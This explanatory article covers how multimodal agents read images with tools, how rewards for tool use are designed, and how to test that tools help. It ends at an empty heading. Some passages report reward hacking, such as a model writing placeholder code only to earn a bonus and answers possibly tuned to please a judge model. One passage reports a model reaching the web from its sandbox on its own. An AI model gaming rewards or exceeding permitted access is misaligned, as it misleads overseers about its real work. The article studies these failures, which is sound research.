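# Multimodal reasoning agents, 3D worlds from single images and long video: how they work, how to judge them and how they can be misused

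## What these systems are

A multimodal reasoning model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop in which it reasons, uses tools such as web search, and reads the results until it finishes the task. A 3D scene generator turns one or a few photographs into a space that a viewer can move through. A video generator makes video from a written description, an image or both, and some can now make videos that last minutes or longer.

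These systems are all neural networks, which pass data through layers of connected nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. Training adjusts the weights each time the network makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. A finished model is essentially a very long list of these numbers and the code to run them.

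### How a language model reads a picture

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted into lists of numbers. Images need a similar conversion. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, used in a model built at Microsoft Research. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides the image into small square blocks and computes a numerical code, called a visual token, for each. A small connecting network, the projector, converts the visual tokens into the same form as the word tokens. The software then inserts them among the words of the question, and the language model processes everything as a single sequence.

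The size of the block determines how much detail survives. Qwen3-VL, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses one token for every 32 by 32 pixels (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026, *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*). A picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels therefore becomes about 900 tokens, while the Microsoft model allows up to 3,600. When Aneja and colleagues raised the limit from 2,048 to 3,600 tokens in a smaller test version, its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding items on dense, high-resolution screens, rose from 9.2 to 17.5, but its score on the mathematics test MathVista barely changed. Extra tokens add a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the sequence's length.

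Developers therefore set a pixel budget, and the software shrinks any larger image before the encoder receives it. A 12-megapixel phone photograph under a budget of 0.8 megapixels keeps one pixel in fifteen. This is why many systems let the model zoom by cropping a region and encoding it again at a larger size. Zooming sometimes helps by restoring lost detail, but it can also make the same pixels readable by spreading them over more tokens. Ge and colleagues tested this on questions that three open models got wrong on the shrunken image and right after a zoom. They enlarged only the pixels that the model had already received. Even with 17 times fewer pixels than the original, this corrected 47 to 73% of the errors, compared with 1 to 3% when they enlarged a random region.

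### Written-out reasoning, tool calls and rewards

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, breaking the problem into smaller steps. It generates each step from the input and the earlier steps, so a good early step helps the later ones, while an early misreading of the picture can spoil them. The steps take time, and simple questions do not need them. Aneja and colleagues trained their model to answer both directly and step by step, with a special marker that selects between the two.

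A model can only output tokens. To do anything else, it writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, such as the coordinates of a region to crop. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the token sequence. *Visual-Seeker* (2026), a system that answers questions about images using the web, gives its model five tools: a text search, a search for pictures that resemble the one supplied, a search for pictures that match a description, a reader that fetches and summarises web pages, and a cropping tool. The process repeats until the model answers or reaches 15 rounds.

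Some models learn to use tools by imitation. For Visual-Seeker, a "teacher" model carried out the searches, and the developers trained their own model to reproduce the records. Reinforcement learning works from scores instead. The model makes attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned it. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *VideoGen-Agent*, used imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards to teach an image-reading model to operate video generators. In the reinforcement stage the model made six attempts at each of 8,000 requests. The reward R gave a weight of 0.5 to the quality of the finished video, which another model judged, 0.4 to sensible use of the tools and 0.1 to correct format. The software then compared each attempt with its five siblings:

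advantage = (R − average of the six) / standard deviation of the six

After a further adjustment to balance the task types, training made the choices in high-advantage attempts more likely and those in low-advantage attempts less likely. The method needs only a score, not a worked solution. Its weakness is that the model learns whatever the scorer rewards, including flaws the scorer fails to detect.

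### What open weights include

Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B, whose weights Alibaba publishes, so they did not have to build a model of their own. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access to it over the internet.

Open-weight models disclose less than open-source ones. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, notes that releasing only the weights leaves out the training code, the full training data and the intermediate versions that developers save during training. Outsiders can test how such a model behaves, but they cannot repeat its training or trace where a bias came in. The licence may also restrict use. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) gives the example of Meta's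 2023 LLaMa, whose terms, according to the Initiative, ruled out commercial reuse. Some developers disclose more than they must. Aneja and colleagues, for example, list the public datasets used to train their model, though some of its data came from other Microsoft teams or was purchased.

### How the generators work

Generators produce pictures instead of reading them, and two methods matter here: diffusion and autoregressive generation. Training a diffusion model means taking clean data, mixing it with random noise and having the network estimate the noise. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of models that read and make video, write the mixture at step k as

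zₖ = √āₖ · z₀ + √(1 − āₖ) · ε

Here z₀ is the clean data, ε is the noise, and āₖ is a number that falls towards 0 as k rises, so the picture gradually disappears. The network receives zₖ, the step number and a condition, which may be text, a reference image or a camera path. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate of the noise and the true ε. To generate an image or video, the software starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in steps. The data is usually a compressed version of the pixels, which a second network decompresses at the end.

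Autoregressive generation produces output piece by piece, each piece conditioned on the pieces already made. Language models write this way, token after token. Some video generators do the same with "video tokens", by which their developers mean entries in a fixed codebook of visual patterns; Wu and colleagues warn that researchers who build video-reading models use the same phrase for the free-form numerical codes that the encoder computes. Other generators combine the two methods. *Looking Ahead* (2026) describes the arrangement: the video consists of chunks of several frames, diffusion makes each chunk, and every chunk takes the earlier ones as its condition. For chunks x₁ to xₙ and a text c, the probability of the whole video is

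p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

The formula doesn't limit the number of chunks, which makes long video possible. But each chunk builds on the generator's own earlier output, including its faults. Drift is the loss of quality, identity or motion that accumulates as a result.

### Cameras, splats and meshes

To draw a scene from a new angle, a program needs the camera's pose, which is its position and direction in space. *DeltaSplat* (2026), a method for building scenes from photographs without measured camera poses, writes the pose as a rotation R and a translation t, and keeps the properties of the lens in a separate matrix K. Depth is the distance from the camera to the surface visible at a given pixel. The pixel gives a direction from the camera and the depth gives the distance along it, so pose and depth together place the pixel at a point in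 space.

A single photograph does not record depth. A toy car near the lens and a real one down the street can fill the same pixels, so the generator has to estimate which one the photograph shows from patterns it learned in training. It also has to invent whatever lies behind objects or outside the frame. A novel view is an image from a camera pose that no input photograph had.

Many systems store the resulting scene as Gaussian splats, a very large number of small, coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids. In *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023), which introduced the technique, each ellipsoid has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing angle. The software sorts the ellipsoids by distance and blends them into an image, fast enough for a viewer to move around freely. A smooth demonstration shows how quickly the system draws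 a scene, but not how long it takes to construct or update it. *Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Scene Reconstruction* (Dahal, Abdelfattah and Rahimi, 2026) treats drawing speed separately from construction and update time.

Splats form a cloud without a definite surface, so a simulated ball has nothing to bounce off. Physics engines and games use a mesh, a surface of joined triangles, for collisions. A scene can look right when rendered as splats even if its mesh has holes.

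### Renderers, simulators and planners

Developers call many of these systems "world models", a term for models that predict how an environment looks or changes. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, the company behind the scene generator Marble, sorts them by what they output. It starts from the loop in reinforcement-learning textbooks, in which an agent takes an action, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives an observation. The state is the complete description of every object, position and velocity, and an observation, such as a camera image, is a partial view of it.

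A renderer outputs observations, which are pixels for people to look at. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that people can measure and programs can compute with. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions, such as a robot's next movement. World Labs illustrates the limits of a renderer with a generated drone video of a city. The buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through the streets below, because the model generated only images of the city and not its geometry.

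Wu and colleagues define this failure more precisely. A video is temporally coherent if neighbouring frames fit together. It is world-consistent if at least one possible course of events, under the assumed physics, could have produced all of its frames. A video in which a room rearranges itself while the camera looks away can be temporally coherent without being world-consistent. A hard cut in an ordinary film breaks temporal coherence but not world consistency.

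World Labs considers simulators the most consequential of the three, but it sells simulation tools, so its ranking deserves some caution. The distinction is useful without the ranking, though the categories overlap. Marble, for example, outputs both splats for viewing and collision meshes for a physics engine. A mesh alone does not make a simulator. According to the essay, generated geometry can look correct but intersect itself or have the wrong scale, which makes the physics computed on it meaningless.

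### Why they belong together

Models that reason about images increasingly direct the generators and check their output. *Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (2026) describes VIGA, which reconstructs an editable 3D scene from one reference image by writing code, rendering the result and inspecting it for errors. *SceneAssistant* (2026) gives its model a new image of the scene and the coordinates of each object after every step. For video, the model in *CollabVR* (2026) plans one action at a time, inspects the clip that the generator returns, and then accepts it, requests another or changes the plan.

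The gains can be large. The agent that Li and colleagues trained raised its generator's score from 56.5 to 75.6 on a benchmark of 600 prompts, and better generation tools raised it to 86.1 without retraining the agent. These scores probably overstate the benefit, because the benchmark covers tasks that generators struggle with on their own and another image-reading model grades the results. But human raters preferred the upgraded system to the best generator alone in 84.3% of comparisons.

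3D scene generators and video generators also work in a similar way, since both produce images conditioned on earlier images. World Labs' Atlas, an autoregressive diffusion model, does both jobs. *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as treating a video as a sequence of images.

Developers use generated worlds to train and test agents. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains robots by reinforcement learning inside a learned world model, because practice on physical machines is slow and expensive. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) ran each version of a robot's control program through 2,000 simulated trials and only 100 real ones. Runway, a video-generation company, reports a correlation of 0.95 between the scores of eight control programs in its generated worlds and their scores on real robots. The generated worlds therefore rank the programs in nearly the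 right order, but the simulated success rates may still differ from the real ones.

A single photograph can pass through all three kinds of system. Suppose it shows a café terrace on a village square, and a user asks an image reasoner when the café closes. The software shrinks the image to fit the pixel limit, which leaves only a few tokens for the board by the door that lists the opening hours. The model calls a tool to crop the board, reads the hours from the enlarged crop and answers.

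A scene generator then takes the same file. It estimates the depth of the visible surfaces, produces novel views from poses around the terrace and converts those views into splats. The houses opposite the café were behind the photographer, so the generator generates them with no image to work from.

Finally, a video generator extends the photograph into a film, generating it in chunks along a camera path across the square. A director agent like the one in *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026) plans the shots, reviews each one and has faulty ones redone. If the lettering on the board changes in the fourth shot, the agent can catch the error by comparing the shot with the photograph. The photograph doesn't show the houses opposite, so the agent can only check that they stay the same from one shot to the next.

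## How a model reasons about an image with tools

Reading the café's opening hours took one crop. Other questions need several tools in turn, because each result determines what to look for next. SenseTime, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model SenseNova-MARS, gives the example of a photograph of a racing driver with a tiny logo on the suit. The task is to find the difference between the year the company whose logo it is was founded and the year the driver was born.

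### One round at a time

Each round adds three items to the model's context: its reasoning, R, a tool call or action, A, and the result or observation, O. With Q for the question and I for the image, *Visual-Seeker* defines the context after round i as

Cᵢ = (Q, I, R₁, A₁, O₁, …, Rᵢ, Aᵢ, Oᵢ)

The model reads all of this before it writes the next round. The racing question could go like this:

1. The model reads the question and the photograph, writes that the logo is too small to make out, and requests a crop. The software cuts out the region and adds the enlarged picture to the context.
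2. The logo is now legible, so the model requests a text search for the company's founding year.
3. The model requests a reverse image search, which looks for web pictures that resemble the photograph. One of the titles that come back names the driver.
4. The model requests a text search for the driver's date of birth.
5. Both dates are now in the context. The model subtracts and writes an answer instead of a tool call, which ends the loop.

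The context only grows, and it is the model's only record of the run. In round 4 the model still has the logo crop and its own earlier reasoning, so it can correct an early guess that a later result contradicts. But if round 3 produces the wrong driver's name, that mistake also stays in the context and can misdirect later searches. Visual-Seeker stops after 15 rounds. *SenseNova-MARS* (Chng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) allows ten, with one tool call in each, and counts a run without an answer as wrong.

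The tools return short results so that the context doesn't fill up. In SenseNova-MARS, a text search fetches five web results, and a separate language model summarises them for the main model, which doesn't receive any details the summary leaves out. The crop tool takes the index of an image in the context and four coordinates between 0 and 1. Crops are also added to the context, so the model can crop them further.

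A model that writes code needs fewer special tools. In *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the model writes Python programs that run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. The sandbox returns the program's output, such as a cropped image, a measurement, a plot or an error message. During reinforcement learning, the model also began to fetch web pages from its code, although none of its supervised examples did so. A developer who wants to limit such a model to approved search tools therefore has to block the sandbox's network access.

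### What a picture costs in tokens

Cropping is worthwhile because large pictures use many tokens. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model merges each two-by-two group of codes from its vision encoder into one visual token. With 16-pixel patches, that gives the 32 by 32 pixels per token that Ge and colleagues used. A photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels then costs

(3,840 × 2,160) / (32 × 32) = 8,100 tokens

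The exact count differs slightly because 2,160 is not a multiple of 32. Shrinking the photograph to 1,280 by 720 reduces the count to 900 tokens, but letters 40 pixels high become about 13 pixels high, less than half the height of a block. If the model then crops a 1,280 by 720 region from the original file, the letters in that region are back at full height, and the crop adds another 900 tokens.

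| What the model receives | Visual tokens | Height of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 8,100 | 40 pixels |
| Shrunk photograph | 900 | about 13 pixels |
| Shrunk photograph and one full-detail crop | 1,800 | 40 pixels in the crop |

The crop saves more than three quarters of the tokens if it contains the letters. Each miss uses another 900 tokens, and after eight crops the model has used as many as the full photograph would have needed. The model also has to use the shrunk picture to choose where to crop, and what it is looking for may not be visible there.

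Token counts are comparable only between models with the same block size. Aneja and colleagues equate their limit of 3,600 tokens with a picture of roughly 1,280 by 720 pixels. That is 16 by 16 pixels per token, so their model uses four times as many tokens as Qwen3-VL on the same picture. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes software that turns a picture into one overview of 728 by 728 pixels and several crops of 504 by 504, with no choice left to the model. This avoids badly aimed crops but uses tokens on regions irrelevant to the question.

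### Training starts with examples

Most developers first train the model on records of successful runs. If x is the question with its image and y is the recorded run, training reduces the loss −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model would write y given x. The tool results in y usually don't count towards the loss, because the model never has to write them.

Larger models usually produce the records. For a version of SenseNova-MARS with 7 billion weights, Chng and colleagues gave the untrained model each candidate question eight times and kept the questions it answered correctly at most once. Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved these with tools, and GPT-4o checked the solutions, which left about 3,000. According to the paper, the versions SenseTime released, with 8 and 32 billion weights, skipped this stage because the Qwen3-VL models they were built on already used tools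 well, although SenseTime describes the stage in its announcement as part of its published model's training.

A teacher model's runs can also be poor training examples. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, found that GPT-4o sometimes made a faulty crop, ignored it and still reached the right answer. A model trained on such runs would learn to ignore its crops. They therefore built their 7,500 records from a template in which the model describes the whole picture, crops the region known to contain the answer, describes the crop, and answers. Some records include a deliberately wrong crop followed by the right one. The training loss excludes the tokens of the wrong crop, so the model learns to correct the mistake but isn't trained to make it.

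Most of the work in *Visual-Seeker* went into writing the questions. The developers began with crowded photographs, picked out a person or object, and followed links through Wikipedia so that the answer would take several searches to find. In 800 cases they added a step whose answer appeared only in a picture on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced example runs for training, which came to about 5,000 when combined with material from other sources. The developers used no reinforcement learning. Their model averaged 39.6% on five search tests, compared with 37.5% for GPT-5 with the same tools.

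Imitation teaches a model how to call a tool but doesn't reliably teach it when to call one. After the supervised stage, DeepEyesV2 called tools on most questions, including many it could answer without them. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of calls.

### Why a model abandons a tool

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it works badly when the model is still poor at using the tool. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four tests that depend on small details in large images. The model averaged 57.6% when it answered directly and 13.2% when it had to use a zoom tool it had never trained with.

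Suppose such a model makes eight attempts at a question. Four use a crop, and one of them is right. The other four answer directly, and three are right. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so every correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. The average advantage is −0.5 for attempts with a crop and +0.5 for those without. The reward reflects only the model's current results with and without the tool, not how much cropping could help after more practice. Training therefore makes cropping rarer, so the model gets less practice and its crops stay bad.

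Su and colleagues call this the learning trap. They add that many training questions don't require a close look at the image, so the model can earn full reward without the tool. Hong and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote some faulty code at first, then stopped writing code and gave short, direct answers.

Rewarding tool use directly produced a different failure. Hong and colleagues added a bonus for writing code, and the model began to write programs that ran. With further training, it settled on exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments, which was enough to earn the bonus.

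### Rewards for using the tool

The reward in Pixel Reasoner pays for tool use only while tool use is rare:

reward = correctness + α · max(H − u, 0) · z + β · min(N − n, 0)

Here u is the share of attempts at the question that used a visual tool, and H is the target share, which Helm and Gurevych give as 30%. z is 1 if this attempt used a tool and 0 if it didn't, n is the number of calls, and N is the number allowed. If only 10% of attempts use the tool, each of those attempts gets a bonus of 0.2α. The bonus falls to zero at 30%. A pointless crop gets the same bonus as a useful one. Each call beyond N lowers the reward by β. The resulting model scored 84% on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs, which was the best result for an open model at the time.

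Alibaba's developers trained Qwen3-VL with a reward based on how many tool calls it makes. According to Helm and Gurevych, a larger model estimates before training how many calls each question needs, and the reward compares the actual number with that estimate. This discourages both too few calls and too many, but the count doesn't measure whether the model cropped the right part of the image.

Helm and Gurevych reward the choice of region instead. When the model has cropped a region and answered correctly, their software generates a decoy crop nearby. It then computes the probability of the model's next piece of reasoning twice, once with the real crop in the context (P) and once with the decoy (P′). The reward for each token is

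log(2P / (P + P′))

It is zero if the two crops make the token equally likely and about 0.29 if the real crop makes it twice as likely. As training goes on, the decoys overlap more with the real crop and become harder to tell from it. This is the "curriculum" in the title, and it needs neither example runs nor labelled regions. The method averaged 75.4% on the four tests and 77.1% after a further stage of reinforcement learning, compared with 74.6% for DeepEyesV2, which had supervised examples. The method suits pictures with a single important region, and Helm and Gurevych did not try to teach the model when not to use the tool.

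### Credit for individual calls

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the same advantage to every token in a run, so a good search can be penalized because the run ended in a bad conclusion. Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) estimated in *TAPO* how often this happens to useful tool calls. In more than half of the failed attempts, at least one call resembled a call from a successful attempt at the same question.

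TAPO reduces the punishment for such calls. It multiplies three numbers: how similar the failed run's call is to one in the successful runs, the share of successful runs that made such a call, and the average advantage of those runs. It then adds a fraction of the product to the failed call's advantage, capping the total at zero. Suppose a failed run has an advantage of −1, its search is 90% similar to one that three of the four successful runs made, and those three runs have an average advantage of +1. The product is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.675. If TAPO adds all of it, the search's advantage rises from −1 to about −0.3.

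This method raised the average score on seven search tests from 62.5% to 65.2% and took 0.06% of the training time. It assumes that a search has about the same value wherever it occurs in a run, and it does not help with questions on which every attempt failed.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, compare the model's answers before and after it uses the tool. Their software interrupts the run just before the call and makes the model answer at once. It asks again when the model has read the result and reasoned about it. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and the value of the call is the second score minus the first. There are four cases:

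- Wrong before, right after: the call was useful, and the whole run gets credit.
- Right before, wrong after: the call was misleading. The blame falls on the code and the reasoning after it, not on the reasoning before the call.
- Right both times: the call was redundant and gets no credit for the answer.
- Wrong both times: the call may have been worth trying, so it gets no blame.

TACO doesn't need a second model to judge the tool calls. But when a run contains several calls, it credits them as a group, because the second answer comes only after the last call. TAPO, by contrast, can separate a good search from a bad crop in the same run.

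### The argument for better data

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, argue that developers should choose better training questions instead of designing more elaborate rewards. If the only reward is for a correct answer, the expected gain from a tool call is

P(correct | call) − P(correct | no call)

When the tool supplies missing evidence, this difference is positive, and the plain reward already favours the call. A question's difficulty alone doesn't show whether evidence is missing, because a model can see the image clearly and still reason badly about it.

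Cui and colleagues therefore test each question from a point partway through the model's own reasoning. They let the model continue four times with a tool's result and four times without it. If the result raises the success rate by at least half, they call the question "repairable", and if it lowers the rate by that much, they call it "harmful". In the remaining cases the model nearly always succeeds, nearly always fails, or varies for reasons unrelated to the tool. Questions with this unrelated variation are a particular problem in ordinary training, because a useless tool call is rewarded when the run succeeds by luck.

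As a check, the researchers repeated the test without returning any tool results. Only 2.3% of questions counted as repairable or harmful, compared with 53% with real results, so few of the labels are due to chance. Reinforcement learning starts with half its questions from the repairable group and a quarter from the harmful group. The software adjusts these shares as the model improves, and this adjustment adds less than 4% to the computation spent on attempts.

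DeepEyesV2 offers some support for this view. Hong and colleagues reserved for reinforcement learning the questions that the base model could solve with tools, and used only simple rewards for correct answers and format. But the data approach doesn't remove the learning trap. A model that crops badly gains nothing from cropping on any question, and Cui and colleagues still begin with 10,000 supervised examples. Their method also has hand-set choices, such as requiring at least 40% of the questions to be repairable. They report better results than DeepEyesV2 and Pixel Reasoner but did not compare with TAPO or TACO, so it is still unclear whether better data works better than finer credit assignment.

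### Three designs and their results

DeepEyesV2 combines code with web search. Hong and colleagues built RealX-Bench, a set of 300 questions that require close looking, searching and reasoning in various combinations. DeepEyesV2 scored 28.3% on it, up from 22.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same search tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.0% and people 70.0%. On MMSearch, whose questions need information from the web, DeepEyesV2 reached 63.7%, about ten points above an earlier model that could only search. Code didn't help on V*, where DeepEyesV2 scored 81.8%, below the 85.6% of its predecessor DeepEyes, which could only crop images.

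SenseNova-MARS combines search with zoom. Its reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for correct format. Because questions differ in difficulty and run length, Chng and colleagues standardise the advantages twice, first across the attempts at each question and then across the training batch. In a test without supervised examples, the second step raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on V* from 53.9 to 79.1.

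Chng and colleagues also built HR-MMSearch, which has 305 high-resolution photographs of events from 2025. Each question is about something that covers less than 5% of the picture, and SenseTime says 60% of the questions need at least three tools. The scores below are percentages. They come from Chng and colleagues, except those for TAPO, which come from Dong and colleagues, who used the same seven tests.

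| Model | MMSearch | HR-MMSearch | Average of seven search tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro without tools | 62.6 | 26.9 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with tools | 74.3 | 48.5 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 66.1 | 48.2 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with tools, no further training | 49.1 | 34.4 | 53.8 |
| SenseNova-MARS-32B | 74.3 | 54.4 | 69.7 |
| SenseNova-MARS-8B | 67.8 | 41.6 | 64.2 |
| TAPO, 8 billion weights | 67.2 | 40.7 | 65.2 |

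Training added 16 points to Qwen3-VL-32B, a large gain, but the trained model's lead over the closed models of late 2025 is much less secure. On average it scored less than one point above Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 beat it on three of the seven tests. GPT-4o judged the answers both during training and in the final tests, so the model may have learned to write answers that this particular judge accepts.

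Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B is trained to write out its reasoning for some questions and answer others directly. Aneja and colleagues made about 20% of its training data step-by-step solutions, mostly in mathematics and science. The rest, such as captions and text recognition, has direct answers. When they let the model use either mode, it scored 75.2 on MathVista, compared with 68.7 when they forced it to answer directly. On diagram questions, it scored 84.8 with either mode allowed and 79.7 when they forced it to reason.

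The model doesn't always choose correctly whether to reason. On MathVerse, another mathematics test, it scored 53.1 when forced to reason and 44.9 when it made the choice itself. For difficult mathematics, users should probably set the marker that forces reasoning.

### What newer systems have changed

Other models score higher than DeepEyesV2 on most of these measures. TACO, which starts from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averages 68.1% on 12 tests of perception, reasoning and general image understanding, compared with 61.2% for DeepEyesV2. At 8 billion weights and with the same training data and tools, TAPO scores slightly higher than SenseNova-MARS on the seven search tests.

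Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, released in March 2026, was less accurate than a smaller model in Aneja and colleagues' own tests. It scored 54.3 on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, with about half as many weights, scored 59.3. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* had reported a score of 80.1 in January, although STEP3-VL-10B can combine several parallel lines of reasoning and the test settings may differ. The Microsoft model's advantage is speed. Aneja and colleagues report that its accuracy is competitive with that of models that use ten times as much time and ten times as many tokens.

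Researchers have also recently questioned how much an agent needs to write before each tool call. In *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026), Zhu, Zhu and colleagues at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University replaced the free reasoning step with a choice among six prewritten texts, such as one telling the model to zoom into part of the image and another telling it to answer from the evidence it has gathered. The model computes how well each text fits the context, and the software inserts the chosen one before the model writes its tool call. Because the texts are fixed, the model can score them all in parallel instead of writing its reasoning word by word.

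A model with 4 billion weights scored 61.4% this way on the seven search tests, level with TAPO at that size. Excluding the time taken by tools, it spent 28 to 54% less time on each question. For small search agents, at least, much of the written reasoning seems to amount to choosing one of a few standard moves. The result may not apply to mathematics, where the answer depends on working through the steps.

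The base models have also improved. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B averages 67.8% on the same 12 tests without any visual tool, close to TACO's 68.1%. Comparing tool-using models therefore shows what the training added only if they share a base model.

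## How to check that a model uses the image and its tools

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. If it says a café closes at six, it may have read the board by the door or guessed, because many cafés close at six. Its written reasoning doesn't settle the question, since a model can request a crop, describe it and then give the same answer it would have given without it. A tester learns more by changing one thing at a time (the picture, the model's access to tools or the results the tools return) and counting how many answers change. Every run should use the same questions, settings and marking rule.

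### Step one: remove or swap the image

The tester asks every question twice, once with its picture and once without. Both versions should ask for a best guess, because some models decline to answer when the picture is missing, and a refusal would count as a wrong answer. Correct answers without the picture come from the wording of the question, general knowledge or luck. On questions with four options, random guessing gets 25% right on average.

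Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, tested Gemini-3-Flash on 1,000 questions from the data that trained DeepEyesV2, with and without the pictures. It answered 73.5% correctly with the picture and 51.2% from the question alone, so it kept about 70% of its score without the picture. This result reflects the questions more than either model. A tester who uses such questions will overestimate how well a model uses images. A simple remedy is to ask the model each question several times without the picture and drop those it answers correctly in most attempts.

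A model may respond differently when the picture is missing because that is an unusual input, so the tester can instead swap in the picture from another question of the same kind. If the answer stays the same although the new picture calls for a different one, the model didn't get its answer from the picture.

Another option is to use a picture that contradicts common sense. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) sets out rules for questions about such pictures. Each question asks about the odd detail without hinting that it is odd, and offers one answer that matches the picture and three that match common sense. For a photograph edited to show a dog with five legs, the question would ask how many legs the dog has, and a model that relies on habit would answer "four". The method needs only one run per question. But it measures how well a model follows the picture over common sense, so a model could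 do badly on it and still read ordinary pictures well.

### Step two: compare answers with and without tools

Total scores can hide most of what tools do. Here is an invented example. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right without tools and 720 right with them. Question by question, the results could look like this:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 640 | 60 |
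| Wrong without tools | 80 | 220 |

The tools corrected 80 wrong answers but made 60 right answers wrong, so the number of right answers rose from 700 to 720. A model that used the tools only where they helped would have got 780 right, so the developer should teach the model when not to use them. The same rise could also come from 20 corrected answers and none made wrong. That would call for a different fix, because the tools would do no harm but would seldom help.

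The mixed result is also weaker evidence that the tools help at all. If the tools did nothing and 140 answers flipped at random, the gap between rescued and spoiled answers would typically be about √140, or 12, so a gap of 20 could be luck. By chance alone, 20 rescued answers and none spoiled would be as unlikely as 20 coin tosses all coming up heads. Answers also vary between identical runs, so the tester should run the version without tools twice. If 50 answers flip in each direction between those two runs, most of the 80 rescued and 60 spoiled answers are noise.

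*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this variation by first collecting five answers to each question without tools. It classes a question as easy if at least four answers are right and as hard if at most one is, and leaves out the rest. It then collects five more answers to each remaining question from the same model, with tools allowed but not required. Tool gain is the share of all these later answers in which the model used a tool and got a hard question right. Tool harm is the share in which it used a tool and got an easy question wrong.

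The table gives average results on five tests for four existing open agents and Beacon, the paper's own model. The last column is the change in overall accuracy when tools are available.

| Model | Tool gain (%) | Tool harm (%) | Gain minus harm (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metis | 1.14 | 1.10 | +0.04 | −0.54 |
| Thyme | 0.19 | 0.12 | +0.06 | +0.73 |
| CodeV | 1.26 | 1.19 | +0.07 | +0.31 |
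| DeepEyesV2 | 7.85 | 6.11 | +1.74 | +0.83 |
| Beacon | 9.29 | 6.16 | +3.14 | +1.96 |

For the existing agents, tool gain barely exceeds tool harm. Thyme, CodeV and Metis used tools on only 4%, 15% and 33% of their attempts at hard questions, so the tools had little chance to help. DeepEyesV2 used them on more than 99% of attempts, hard or easy. Tool gain and tool harm both include some luck, because a model that gets a question right one time in five will sometimes get it right after a useless tool call. A tester can estimate the luck by asking the hard and easy questions again without tools.

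### What Beacon's training changed

Beacon starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and writes Python code to crop, rotate, measure or calculate. Its imitation stage mixes 15,000 runs that use code with 30,000 that answer directly, so that the model doesn't learn to write code for everything. In the reinforcement stage, the reward for a correct answer that used code drops from 1 to 0.25 if any of the eight attempts at the question succeeded without code.

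The other change applies to questions on which all eight attempts fail, which ordinarily teach the model nothing. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves the question and then writes a hint that leaves out the answer. Beacon makes eight more attempts with the hint. Training then removes the hint from the input, so the model learns to take the successful steps without it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve gain minus harm, which was 1.61 points after imitation, 1.39 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 3.14 with both changes. But Beacon still used tools on 77% of its attempts at easy questions, and its tool harm was the highest of the five models. Its advantage comes from solving more hard questions with tools. Across the five tests, the base model averaged 49.8%, Beacon without tools 51.6% and Beacon with tools 53.5%, so roughly half of the improvement does not come from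 using tools.

The data-centred training of Cui and colleagues is a second example in which tools help more than they harm. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, their model's net gain from tools rose from −2.8 points after the imitation stage to +4.4 after reinforcement learning. The gain stayed near zero on MathVision, a mathematics test where looking more closely at the image seldom supplies the missing information. When they removed the training questions on which tools do harm, the net gain on OCRBench fell to −3.5. The model apparently needs to train on such questions to learn when not to call a tool.

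### Which errors the tools remove

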